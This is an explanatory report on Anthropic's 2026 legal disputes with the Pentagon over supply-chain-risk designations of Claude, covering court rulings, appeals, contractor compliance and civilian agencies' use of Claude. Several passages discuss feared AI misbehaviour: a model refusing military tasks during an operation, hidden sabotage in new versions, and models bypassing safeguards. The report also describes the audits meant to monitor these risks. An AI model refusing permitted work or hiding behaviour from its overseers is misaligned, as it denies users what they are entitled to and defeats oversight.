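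The statutes' wording makes the different outcomes easy to defend. Section 3252 limits the label to an adversary and refers to someone who may "otherwise subvert" a system, while Section 4713 uses "otherwise manipulate". Subversion implies hostile intent more clearly than manipulation does. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic's conduct met one definition but not the other, although Henderson thought it met neither.

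The statutes also explain part of the disagreement about evidence. Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its software, and there was almost none. Katsas considered whether Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from doing a military task, and Anthropic had published a good deal about those restrictions. The Washington judges were also reviewing the June refusal to reconsider, so they had a later decision and Anthropic's objections as well as Michael's four-page memorandum.

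The courts disagreed about what the Pentagon can do to protect itself. In San Francisco, the Justice Department argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot properly evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). Lin pointed to the Pentagon's own testing of new versions. The D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's control over future versions as a danger in itself. These answers address partly different problems. Testing would probably reveal a restriction that Anthropic had announced, but it would not oblige Anthropic to remove it. Testing is less reliable at finding a restriction that Anthropic had hidden, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not depend on anyone hiding anything.

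Lin and the majority disagreed partly about when to defer to officials. Lin wanted officials to explain why stubborn bargaining suggested future sabotage before she would trust their forecast. The majority accepted that a supplier that refuses one use may impede others, and then gave officials wide room to decide how much of that risk to bear. The broader definition made this easier, because officials have far less to explain when they predict that Anthropic will act on its stated principles than when they predict that it will betray its customer.

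The rulings disagree about motive, though both courts reasoned from the same two years of calm. Katsas noted that Anthropic had spoken out for years without reprisal, and inferred that its speech had not caused the designation. Lin noted that the two usage restrictions had been in force for years without anyone calling them a security risk, and inferred that the restrictions had not caused it. Each inference weakens the other side's theory without proving the judge's own. The Pentagon's demand for the clause and the public fight about it were new in early 2026.

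They also used different legal tests. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without it. She was also willing to count bargaining over a contract as speech. Katsas asked whether Anthropic had proved that its speech caused the exclusion, and he treated Anthropic's refusal of the clause as separate from its advocacy. A company can win a case with mixed motives much more easily under Lin's test.

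Part of the conflict between the rulings comes from the different measures the courts reviewed. Lin reviewed a ban at civilian agencies and the secondary boycott, neither of which has much to do with a Pentagon contract clause. Katsas reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, for which the refusal is a natural explanation. One could reasonably believe that the Pentagon dropped Claude because of the contract and that the administration then went much further to punish the company. But Lin also found retaliation in the Pentagon's Section 3252 designation, and Hegseth signed the Section 4713 determination on the same day for largely the same reasons, so at least one of the courts is wrong about why he made those designations.

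Lin and the majority also really disagree about notice. Section 4713 has an exception for urgent cases and Section 3252 doesn't, but the Constitution's requirements don't depend on which label an agency chooses. Lin saw no emergency, while the majority accepted a need for speed even though the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for months. The facts favor Lin on this point, but the majority could cite a full round of objections and a written refusal, which make the lack of a hearing look less serious.

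### The delay before the ruling took effect

The panel delayed the formal effect of its decision. An appeals court's judgment takes effect when the clerk issues a document called the mandate. The D.C. Circuit ordinarily tells the clerk to withhold it until the deadline for requesting a rehearing has passed or, if a party requests one in time, until seven days after the court resolves the request.

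The delayed mandate left the designation in effect. It had applied since 4 March, and the judges had refused to suspend it in April. MeriTalk reported at the time that contractors therefore could not use Anthropic's models on their defense contracts. The September decision left that restriction in place, so issuing the mandate would not change it. The delay would have mattered more if Anthropic had won, because the Pentagon could then have kept enforcing the designation until the clerk issued the mandate.

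The Ninth Circuit had paused the government's appeal from Lin's preliminary injunction until the D.C. Circuit case ended. A case arguably remains open until the mandate issues, so the timing of the D.C. Circuit's mandate may have affected how long the appeal stayed paused.

### Reactions on the day

Reuters reported in Federal Times that neither the White House nor the Pentagon immediately responded to its requests for comment. Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed. "We remain confident in our position and are considering all options, including further review," a spokesperson told CNBC, according to Stanciuc. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business and hurt its reputation ahead of its planned share sale.

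Supporters of the Pentagon were less reserved than the Pentagon itself. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, wrote for a conservative legal site that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point. In her reading, the military may avoid an AI company whose limits might hamper vital missions. Lin had agreed with that much in August, when she left the Pentagon free to choose its supplier. The September decision added that the Pentagon may keep such a supplier out of its contractors' work for the military.

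That addition worried the technology industry. Jones (2026), in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, described the same-day response of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had joined a brief for Anthropic. A week later, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) called the precedent "troubling" and argued that it broadened the meaning of supply chain risk and increased uncertainty for contractors.

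Bot Mutiny reported that WIRED expected the label to stay in place indefinitely and both rulings to face years of appeals. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

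## The appeals and the position of contractors, October to December

By October each side had lost a case. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision upholding the Section 4713 designation. The government could appeal Lin's August judgment to the Ninth Circuit, where its earlier appeal from her March injunction was on hold. In the meantime, the designation kept military contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but Lin's order protected their other business with Anthropic.

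### The petition for rehearing

Anthropic petitioned on 13 October for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. It filed 18 days after the decision, within the 45 days that the D.C. Circuit allows when the government is a party. The three judges are unlikely to side with Anthropic, because Katsas or Rao would have to change position. A rehearing by the full court needs the votes of a majority of the active judges, which is at most six because the court has 11 seats.

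The federal appellate rules discourage these rehearings. A party must show that the panel's decision conflicts with one by the Supreme Court, the same court or another appeals court, or that the case raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic claimed exceptional importance and conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, D.C. Circuit precedent and Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A conflict with Lin's ruling does not count under the rules, because she is a trial judge. Her ruling can still help show that the case is important, and it would matter more if the Ninth Circuit upheld it.

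On the statute, Anthropic argued that the majority had conferred "virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. The words in brackets matter because any agency head can use Section 4713. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that American firms risk punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. "Virtually unchecked" is an exaggeration, since officials must still make written findings and notify Congress, but those steps offer little protection if judges rarely question the findings. The statutory argument is probably Anthropic's best one for a rehearing, because it raises a legal question that divided the panel and affects every supplier.

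Anthropic also objected that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires. It said he had invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority was wrong to call any error harmless. The majority had relied partly on the Pentagon's reconsideration in June. Anthropic had complained at the time that the government should have told it sooner that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the label (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). The delay seems to have been short, so this complaint adds little to its case.

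The constitutional argument about notice is more serious. Anthropic said that D.C. Circuit precedent requires notice and a chance to respond before a national security designation, unless officials show a particular need to act first. It complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison presumably refers to *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), in which the D.C. Circuit required the State Department to hear from certain groups before labeling them terrorist organizations. A three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier panel, so a real conflict with that decision would be a standard reason for the full court to hear Anthropic's case.

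The government can reply that a terrorist designation does far more damage than exclusion from military contracts, and that Hegseth had warned Anthropic three days ahead. Winning on this point might not help Anthropic much, because in 2001 the court left the terrorist designations in place while the State Department heard the groups' objections.

Anthropic's free speech argument relied on Hegseth's words, including "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "defective altruism", and on Lin's finding of direct evidence that speech had motivated the parallel designation. The majority did not dispute what Hegseth had written, but it disagreed about what had caused the exclusion. The full court has less reason to take up this argument, because full courts usually prefer questions of law to disputes over what the evidence proves.

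The petition also repeated that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude on classified systems. By September this was no longer the main issue, because the majority had relied on the company's control over future versions. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June presidential memo that deals with that concern more directly. The memo barred AI vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on without the government's prior approval. Such a rule addresses much of the Pentagon's fear without excluding any vendor, but it came after the designation and would not stop a vendor that was willing to break it.

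### Where the petition stood

The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation. Appellate rules also barred it from responding to the rehearing petition in court unless the judges requested a response. Judges ordinarily do so before granting a petition, so a request would be the first public sign that they were interested in rehearing the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of 16 November mentions no such request, although a short summary could easily omit one.

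The D.C. Circuit normally accepts supporting briefs from outside groups on a rehearing petition only by invitation. Anthropic instead cited the fifteen briefs its supporters had filed before the panel ruled as evidence that the case mattered to people outside the company.

As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the full court is willing to do this, but they are weak evidence of how often it does, since the judges turned down many other petitions in those years.

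Anthropic's petition has a much better chance than an ordinary one, because Democratic presidents appointed most of the active judges and Henderson, a Republican appointee, has already voted for the company. Morse may still be too confident in calling success "likely", since judges who dislike the majority's reading might prefer to leave a national security dispute to the Supreme Court. The petition was most likely still pending in early December.

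### The government's appeals in the Ninth Circuit

The government's first appeal, No. 26-2011, concerns only the March preliminary injunction. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) described the appeal as an escalation, but the Ninth Circuit soon paused it at the government's request. The government had to file a motion within 21 days after the D.C. Circuit case ended.

That deadline depends on when the case ended. Counting from the September decision, the government had until 16 October. But Anthropic filed its petition three days before then, and the D.C. Circuit had withheld its mandate, so the government had good reason to say that the case was still open. The 21 days would then begin only after the court had dealt with the petition. A cautious lawyer would still have filed a short status report by 16 October. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary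 of the San Francisco case, last revised on 19 October, called the Ninth Circuit case ongoing and mentioned no motion.

This first appeal is probably moot, because Lin replaced the preliminary injunction with a permanent one on 27 August. Appeals courts normally dismiss an appeal from a preliminary injunction at that point, because reversing it would change nothing. The government needed to file a new notice of appeal to challenge the permanent injunction.

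The government had 60 days to appeal, which made Monday 26 October the deadline. A motion asking Lin to alter her judgment would have paused the clock, but it was due by 24 September. If the government missed the October deadline, it could ask her for an extension until 25 November by showing good cause or excusable neglect. Courts apply these limits strictly. The Supreme Court held in *Bowles v. Russell* (2007) that judges cannot excuse a late civil appeal when a statute sets the deadline, even if the trial judge gave the party the wrong date.

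It is uncertain whether the government met the deadline to appeal. The Clearinghouse mentions no appeal from the August judgment, but its account dates from a week before the deadline. Reporters had expected an appeal since August, but their expectation is not evidence that the government filed one. Filing a notice of appeal to keep the option open would have taken almost no effort, since the notice is short and the government can withdraw it later.

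An appeal does not suspend an injunction by itself, and Lin had refused to suspend her order for even seven days. To get a stay, the government would have to ask her again and then ask the Ninth Circuit, showing that it was likely to win and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. That would be difficult, since it had named no harm from the March injunction. It also had less need for a stay because the Section 4713 designation still allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude. The Clearinghouse records Lin's refusal but no stay.

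If the government did appeal, the September decision gave it a useful argument that the question of motive needed a trial. Lin had decided that question without one, which a judge may do only when no reasonable person could find for the other side on the facts. But Katsas and Rao looked at much of the same evidence and concluded that the contract dispute had caused the exclusion.

Anthropic could reply that Lin was explaining a wider set of measures than the D.C. Circuit reviewed. A trial might not restore the Section 3252 designation, because Lin also struck it down on statutory grounds.

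### How the rulings apply to one contractor

An engineering firm might sell the Pentagon a program that uses Claude to sort intelligence reports, have its staff use Claude on an unclassified Pentagon contract for truck maintenance, and also use Claude to write software for a chain of hospitals.

| Use | What the Section 4713 designation forbids | What Lin's order protects | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
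| Sorting intelligence reports in a Pentagon system | Supplying the software with Claude in it, unless the Pentagon grants an exemption | Nothing of practical value, since the surviving designation also covers this system | Whether the firm may keep code that Claude wrote earlier |
| Unclassified truck maintenance contract | Building Claude into what the firm delivers, and probably using it to process controlled information | Freedom from any demand that rests only on the Directives or the Section 3252 designation | Whether minor office use counts |
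| Software for hospitals | Nothing | The right to keep buying from Anthropic without punishment under the Hegseth Directive | How to separate shared systems, and how to prove quiet retaliation |

Section 4713 governs procurement, much as Section 3252 does. The Pentagon can use it to keep an excluded supplier out of contracts and subcontracts, but not to ban a company from having a Claude subscription. The company therefore has to check what its contracts and contracting officers require, as well as the designation itself.

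When the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation, it did not revive the secondary boycott. Lin had vacated the boycott, and nothing in Section 4713 authorizes one. Contractors might think otherwise because the boycott appeared in Hegseth's post of 27 February. In its brief to the court, Anthropic (2026) listed that post among the documents behind the designation, together with a notice and a determination dated 3 March.

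The formal determination is narrower than the post. The April order, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, describes it as a finding about "procuring AI goods or services from Anthropic". Bot Mutiny reported that in September the majority upheld the Pentagon's concern about the integration of Claude into its information systems "by the Department or its contractors". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) described the restriction as covering contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work.

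The intelligence software runs Claude inside a military system, which the designation is meant to prevent. The firm has to replace Claude with another model or apply for one of the exemptions that Davies's March memo allowed.

Code that Claude helped to write is a harder case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that contractors supply some products that contain Claude and others created with its help "to various degrees". The September majority worried mainly that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. Finished code cannot do that, because Claude is not involved when it runs. The code could in theory contain a hidden flaw, but engineers can read and test ordinary code much more thoroughly than they can inspect a model. The case for removing such code is therefore weak, although a cautious contracting officer might still insist on it.

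The firm cannot assume that unclassified work on its truck maintenance contract is safe. Section 4713 covers information technology and expressly includes processing controlled unclassified information on a contractor's own computers. Such information is not secret, but the government requires people to protect it. Some technical drawings fall into this category, and the designation probably allows the Pentagon to forbid an engineer from uploading them to Claude.

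The firm has a better argument about minor uses. The statute takes its definition of information technology from another law, which excludes equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a federal contract". Using the firm's general Claude subscription to correct the grammar in a progress report may therefore fall outside the designation. Relying on this argument is risky, because no court has yet applied the exception to an AI subscription and the Pentagon can impose a stricter rule by contract.

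Lin's order could help if such a rule were based only on the Hegseth Directive or the Section 3252 designation. It would help much less if the Pentagon cited Section 4713 or gave an ordinary business reason. The firm should therefore ask the contracting officer to state in writing which uses the Pentagon forbids and under what authority.

**The hospital software.** The designation does not reach this work. Only the secondary boycott did, and the government may no longer enforce it.

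In practice the protection has gaps. If the firm uses the same network, code library or help desk for its hospital and Pentagon work, it can accidentally use Claude in the Pentagon work. A larger contractor that hires the firm may also demand that it drop Claude everywhere, and Lin's injunction does not bind private companies acting on their own. The firm would also find it hard to prove that the Pentagon had denied it a contract because of its commercial use of Claude. Because it was not a party to the San Francisco case, its most practical option would probably be to give the evidence to Anthropic, which can ask Lin to enforce her order.

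### The advice contractors received

Lawyers had been advising contractors since the start of the dispute. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) offered practical guidance on 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued. The advice had to change with almost every ruling. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (HSF Kramer, 2026) used "for now" in the titles of two notes on the case that spring.

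Holland & Knight's *Anthropic, Supply Chain Risk and the Future of AI in Federal Contracting* (2026) announced a webinar for contractors whose compliance teams were "scrambling" because of the designation. The webinar took place on 27 August, hours before Lin issued her decision, so its advice could not account for the ruling. The firm also told contractors that AI adoption was not slowing down, which made the compliance problem harder to avoid.

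After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. For a company that does nearly all its business with the Pentagon, stopping altogether is sensible because it avoids the cost of keeping two sets of tools and the danger of mixing them up. It also reduces the risk of a false statement. A contractor that tells the Pentagon it has removed Claude, while knowing or recklessly ignoring that it has not, could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

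The advice makes less sense for the firm in the example if most of its revenue comes from hospitals. By dropping Claude in that work, it would give up a lawful product to avoid a risk that better record-keeping could reduce. If many companies did the same, Anthropic would lose much of the business that the secondary boycott had threatened, even if no official enforced it. Lin's order cannot prevent this, because companies are free to stop using Claude out of caution.

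A firm could take a middle course by listing every product that contains Claude, including tools from other suppliers, and keeping Pentagon work on separate accounts and computers. It could also design its software so that it can change models quickly, which would be useful whichever side wins. CCIA, the technology trade group that criticized the September decision, mentioned the uncertainty for contractors in the title of its analysis. Some of that uncertainty comes less from AI than from two courts having ruled on overlapping measures. But because the majority read "manipulate" broadly, a contractor now also has to consider whether the Pentagon might apply the same label to whichever model replaces Claude.

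### Possible outcomes

| Outcome | Effect on Pentagon work | Effect on commercial and civilian work |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit refuses a rehearing | The exclusion continues | None |
| D.C. Circuit agrees to a rehearing | The exclusion continues unless the court also stays it | None |
| Full court rejects the designation under the statute | The exclusion under Section 4713 ends | Contractors have less reason to avoid Claude |
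| Full court finds only a procedural fault | The Pentagon must reconsider, and the label may stay in the meantime | None |
| Government did not appeal the August judgment, or loses its appeal | None | Lin's protection continues |
| Ninth Circuit reverses the August judgment in full | The Section 3252 designation returns alongside the other one | The protection against the Directives ends |

If the D.C. Circuit refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear it, and the government will no longer be able to tell the Ninth Circuit that the rehearing petition is keeping the Washington case open.

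An agreement by the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case would not by itself suspend the designation. The court normally cancels the panel's judgment when it grants a rehearing, but that would not lift the designation, which Hegseth made and the judges refused to suspend in April. Anthropic would have to ask for a stay again, and the engineering firm would still have to keep Claude out of its intelligence software until Anthropic got one.

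A final victory would help Anthropic most if the full court adopted Henderson's reading of the statute, because the Pentagon could no longer use Section 4713 against a supplier for openly enforcing its own terms of use. If Anthropic won on free speech grounds, the Pentagon could try again with evidence of a motive unrelated to speech. If Anthropic won only because it had received inadequate notice, the Pentagon could hold a hearing and reach the same result. None of these outcomes would require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept it in a contractor's product, and the Pentagon could still demand an "all lawful uses" clause.

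The Ninth Circuit could also reverse only part of the ruling. It could reject Lin's finding of retaliation but agree that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first. Most of the relief would then probably survive, since the due process ruling also covers the Presidential Directive. The court could also narrow the injunction, for example by removing agencies that had taken only preliminary steps.

A complete reversal would matter more outside the Pentagon than inside it. The Section 3252 designation covers only national security systems, and the Pentagon can already exclude Claude from those under Section 4713. But civilian agencies could resume the ban that Trump ordered in February, and Hegseth's post would no longer be subject to a court order. The government would struggle to enforce the secondary boycott openly because it has conceded that the boycott had no legal effect, but contractors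 would lose their clearest protection against informal pressure.

If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's retaliation ruling and the September decision also stood, two appeals courts would disagree about why the same officials acted in the same week, and neither could overrule the other. The Supreme Court often takes cases to settle disagreements between appeals courts on points of law, but it is less interested in disagreements about evidence. The justices would be more likely to take the case if the two courts also differed on when officials must give a company notice, or on which side has to prove what caused the punishment.

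## Civilian agencies, intelligence users and the White House

Other parts of the government were buying Claude while the Pentagon was removing it from its systems. The Section 4713 designation did not prevent this, because Hegseth had made it only for his own department. The Presidential Directive had covered every agency, but Lin had blocked it since March, so Claude's return to civilian agencies began almost five months before the August ruling.

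### Purchases before the ruling

On 27 February, the General Services Administration (GSA) dropped Claude from its AI service and removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies order from. Edward Forst, who heads GSA, said in its announcement that building AI for the government demands "alignment, trust, and a willingness to make hard calls."

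Five weeks later, after Lin's preliminary injunction, GSA withdrew that announcement and restored Anthropic to the catalog and to its AI services. On 6 April the government reported to Lin that it had sent the injunction to all the other agencies, told staff to stop carrying out the Directives, rescinded earlier guidance against Anthropic and restored access to its products, according to an update to a legal article on Mondaq.

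These steps are poor evidence that officials trusted Anthropic again, because a court had ordered them to stop enforcing the ban and GSA gave the injunction as its reason. New orders are better evidence, because Lin never required anyone to buy anything. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July through Carahsoft, which resells software to the government. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders in early March. In late summer the top IT official at the department, which first bought Claude in 2024, said that "everybody wants" it, FedScoop reported on 4 September.

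### Purchases after the ruling

GSA also negotiates government-wide discounts with technology companies through its OneGov program. Anthropic joined in August 2025 and offered Claude to agencies for $1 per user. The offer was due to end on 30 September 2026. On 17 September, three weeks after the ruling, GSA's website showed that Anthropic had extended the offer to 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

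A new agreement followed on 27 October. It gives agencies 40 percent off Anthropic's usage prices, with no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Agencies now pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, so a department's bill depends on how much its staff use Claude. Analysts at the research firm Gartner warned that such bills are hard to predict.

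The ruling probably had little to do with the timing of GSA's agreement with Anthropic. GSA was replacing several promotional AI deals that were about to expire, and it had reached a similar agreement with OpenAI in early September. OpenAI gave GSA a 50 percent discount, but the two companies' list prices may differ, so this does not show that Anthropic got worse treatment. The ruling did make it less likely that a revived ban would cut short a new agreement. GSA went further than the ruling required by negotiating a better price with a company it had expelled in February.

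The Department of Health and Human Services changed course even more sharply. It had given Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. On 27 February it announced that it would disable the product, and the following Monday it told employees to identify alternatives. On 19 October it published a notice that it planned to award Anthropic a contract without competition, to keep its existing Claude service running until it could open the work to competing bids. The department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarizing and data analysis.

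Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had called the government's position contradictory in September, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission that the department depended on Claude, and that avoiding the trouble of switching is "not a normal justification" for skipping a competition (FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026)). Her criticism seems fair, since several companies sell tools that can draft and summarize. It also makes the contract weaker evidence of trust. The department may have kept Claude because moving tens of thousands of employees to another product is a nuisance, much as the Pentagon kept using it in Iran after calling it a security threat.

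Anthropic did not necessarily recover everything it had lost, because an injunction against enforcing a ban does not bring back customers who have already switched. The Food and Drug Administration, part of the same department, had used Claude in its Elsa chatbot and began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini after the February ban. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a partner whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a rival model to serve that agency.

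### Mythos, from April to July

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, a program to use the model for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding software flaws before attackers do. The company had briefed senior officials at several agencies before giving anyone outside access to the model. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers.

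On 17 April, seven weeks after the President described the people who ran Anthropic as "Leftwing nut jobs", Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive" in evidence that the government did not dispute.

Around the time of the meeting, journalists reported that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, was preparing rules for using Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks before. On 6 July Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the federal cybersecurity agency was using Mythos to audit government code. FedScoop drew attention to that report after the August ruling. None of these reports shows how heavily any agency relied on the model.

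The Commerce Department took the opposite approach on 12 June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Export controls restrict which technology a company may provide to foreigners. A company that sells over the internet cannot easily identify every foreign user, which may be why Anthropic had to withdraw the models for all customers.

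The administration said it was concerned that the models could bypass their security restrictions. The Commerce Department thought the safeguards on Anthropic's models might be too weak, while the Pentagon feared that Anthropic's limits would stop Claude from doing what commanders asked. Anthropic could have satisfied one department without satisfying the other.

The export controls may also have affected the government's own work. FedScoop cited a *New York Times* report of 23 June about the National Security Agency losing access to an Anthropic tool. The report appeared while the controls were in force, but the loss could have had another cause.

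Anthropic and the administration agreed on new guardrails within weeks. Lutnick first reopened Mythos to companies and agencies in late June, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its own platforms and on cloud services (Edwards 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* described this as the end of a weekslong dispute. Officials' cooperation on Mythos did not result from Lin's ruling, which came later, in August.

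### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump met representatives of the leading American AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the Section 4713 designation four days earlier, and 29 September was also the Pentagon's deadline for removing all of Anthropic's products. Anthropic signed the Accord, as did OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explained that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

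*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, give the dates that the White House published:

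- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a plan for technical controls, including controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance.

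The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. As of early December, the first deadlines had not arrived.

None of these commitments covers military use, autonomous weapons, surveillance or the "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic could therefore sign without giving up either of its usage restrictions, and the White House could accept its signature without endorsing those restrictions.

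The audits could still help with the Pentagon's fear of hidden behavior in a new version of Claude, since an independent auditor with good access might find it or at least make it harder to hide. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and the published terms do not require the auditor to report to the Pentagon. An audit would do even less about the D.C. Circuit majority's concern, the principles that Anthropic openly trains into Claude, because the auditor would only confirm that the training had worked.

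The task force also brought Anthropic together with officials who had acted against it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its vice chairs is Michael, who wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic a hostile party. Another is Scott Kupor, who became head of the Office of Personnel Management in 2025. That office blocked Claude within hours of the President's post. Michael and Kupor both attended the December meeting. Their attendance shows that the administration was willing to work with Anthropic on safety while the label stood, but it is little evidence of whether Michael had changed his mind about the label.

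The administration's interest in AI safety also extended to investigating the companies. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the inquiry, which had begun in the summer, concerned possible violations of consumer protection law. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios. Because the inquiry also covers OpenAI, which supplies the Pentagon, it is not evidence of further retaliation against Anthropic.

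### Does the cooperation undercut the Pentagon's case?

Lin thought it did, at least for the designation she reviewed, and the argument has become somewhat stronger since August. If Anthropic wanted to harm the United States, a model that audits government code would be an excellent way to do it, because the model could overlook flaws an enemy wanted to exploit. Officials who seriously expected sabotage would have kept Mythos away from that work before worrying about Claude's use in drafting memos.

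The Pentagon's defenders can reply that an agency should judge a product by how it plans to use it. An employee at the health department loses a few minutes if Claude refuses to summarize a document, but soldiers may die if it refuses to help identify incoming drones. Section 4713 allows for such differences by leaving the decision to each agency head. Agencies also sometimes use a tool they distrust because they have nothing as good, and they can have engineers check a software flaw that Mythos reports before acting on it.

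Which argument is better depends on what the Pentagon fears. Sabotage by a hostile company would be dangerous almost everywhere, especially in intelligence and cybersecurity, so the government's use of Mythos makes that fear much harder to justify. The risk of refusal varies with the task. An agency could sensibly use Mythos to search code for flaws and still decline to put Claude in a weapons system, particularly since neither of the two usage restrictions limits that search.

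That distinction helps the government more in Washington, where the majority relied mainly on restrictions Anthropic had announced, than in San Francisco, where the government's case depended on hidden tampering.

But the argument about different uses cannot justify the Presidential Directive, because Trump banned Claude at every agency for every purpose, regardless of how much a refusal would matter. If the health department may reasonably decide that Claude suits its needs, the President had no good security reason to take that decision away from it.

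The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos is the hardest case for the Pentagon to explain because the agency is part of the Pentagon, so Hegseth cannot attribute the decision to another department. The Pentagon could have granted an exemption, but it has not publicly explained how the agency came to use the model. An exemption would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's finding that no milder measure was reasonably available, because it would suggest that the Pentagon could separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones in at least one sensitive setting. The government's best answer is the one Katsas gave, that examining every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and costly.

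## Talks over military safeguards

As of early December 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic do not appear to have resumed negotiating over the two usage restrictions. They are last known to have exchanged contract drafts on 4 March, more than five months before Lin's ruling. By then they were close to agreeing on the wording, though probably not on the principle behind it.

### The negotiation, December to March

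Michael and Amodei traded emails and draft contract language for three months. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) reports that the emails were released in a court filing late on 30 June.

In early December Michael asked Amodei his question about hypersonic missiles. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that the answer outraged Michael. The exchange probably took place at the 4 December meeting where, according to Michael's sworn account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception. In February a defense official told a similar story, but about a nuclear strike, and Anthropic denied it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the two accounts "starkly different".

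The contract matters more here than anyone's memory of the meeting. Albergotti reported that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defense. With that exception, an officer facing a missile attack would not have needed to call anyone. But a list of exceptions covers only the emergencies negotiators anticipate, so Michael had reason to worry about others even if Anthropic's account of the conversation is right.

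The talks then stalled for weeks, partly because Amodei fell ill. While they were stalled, Hegseth issued the AI strategy memo on 9 January that made the clause mandatory. On 14 January, Michael wrote to Amodei that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

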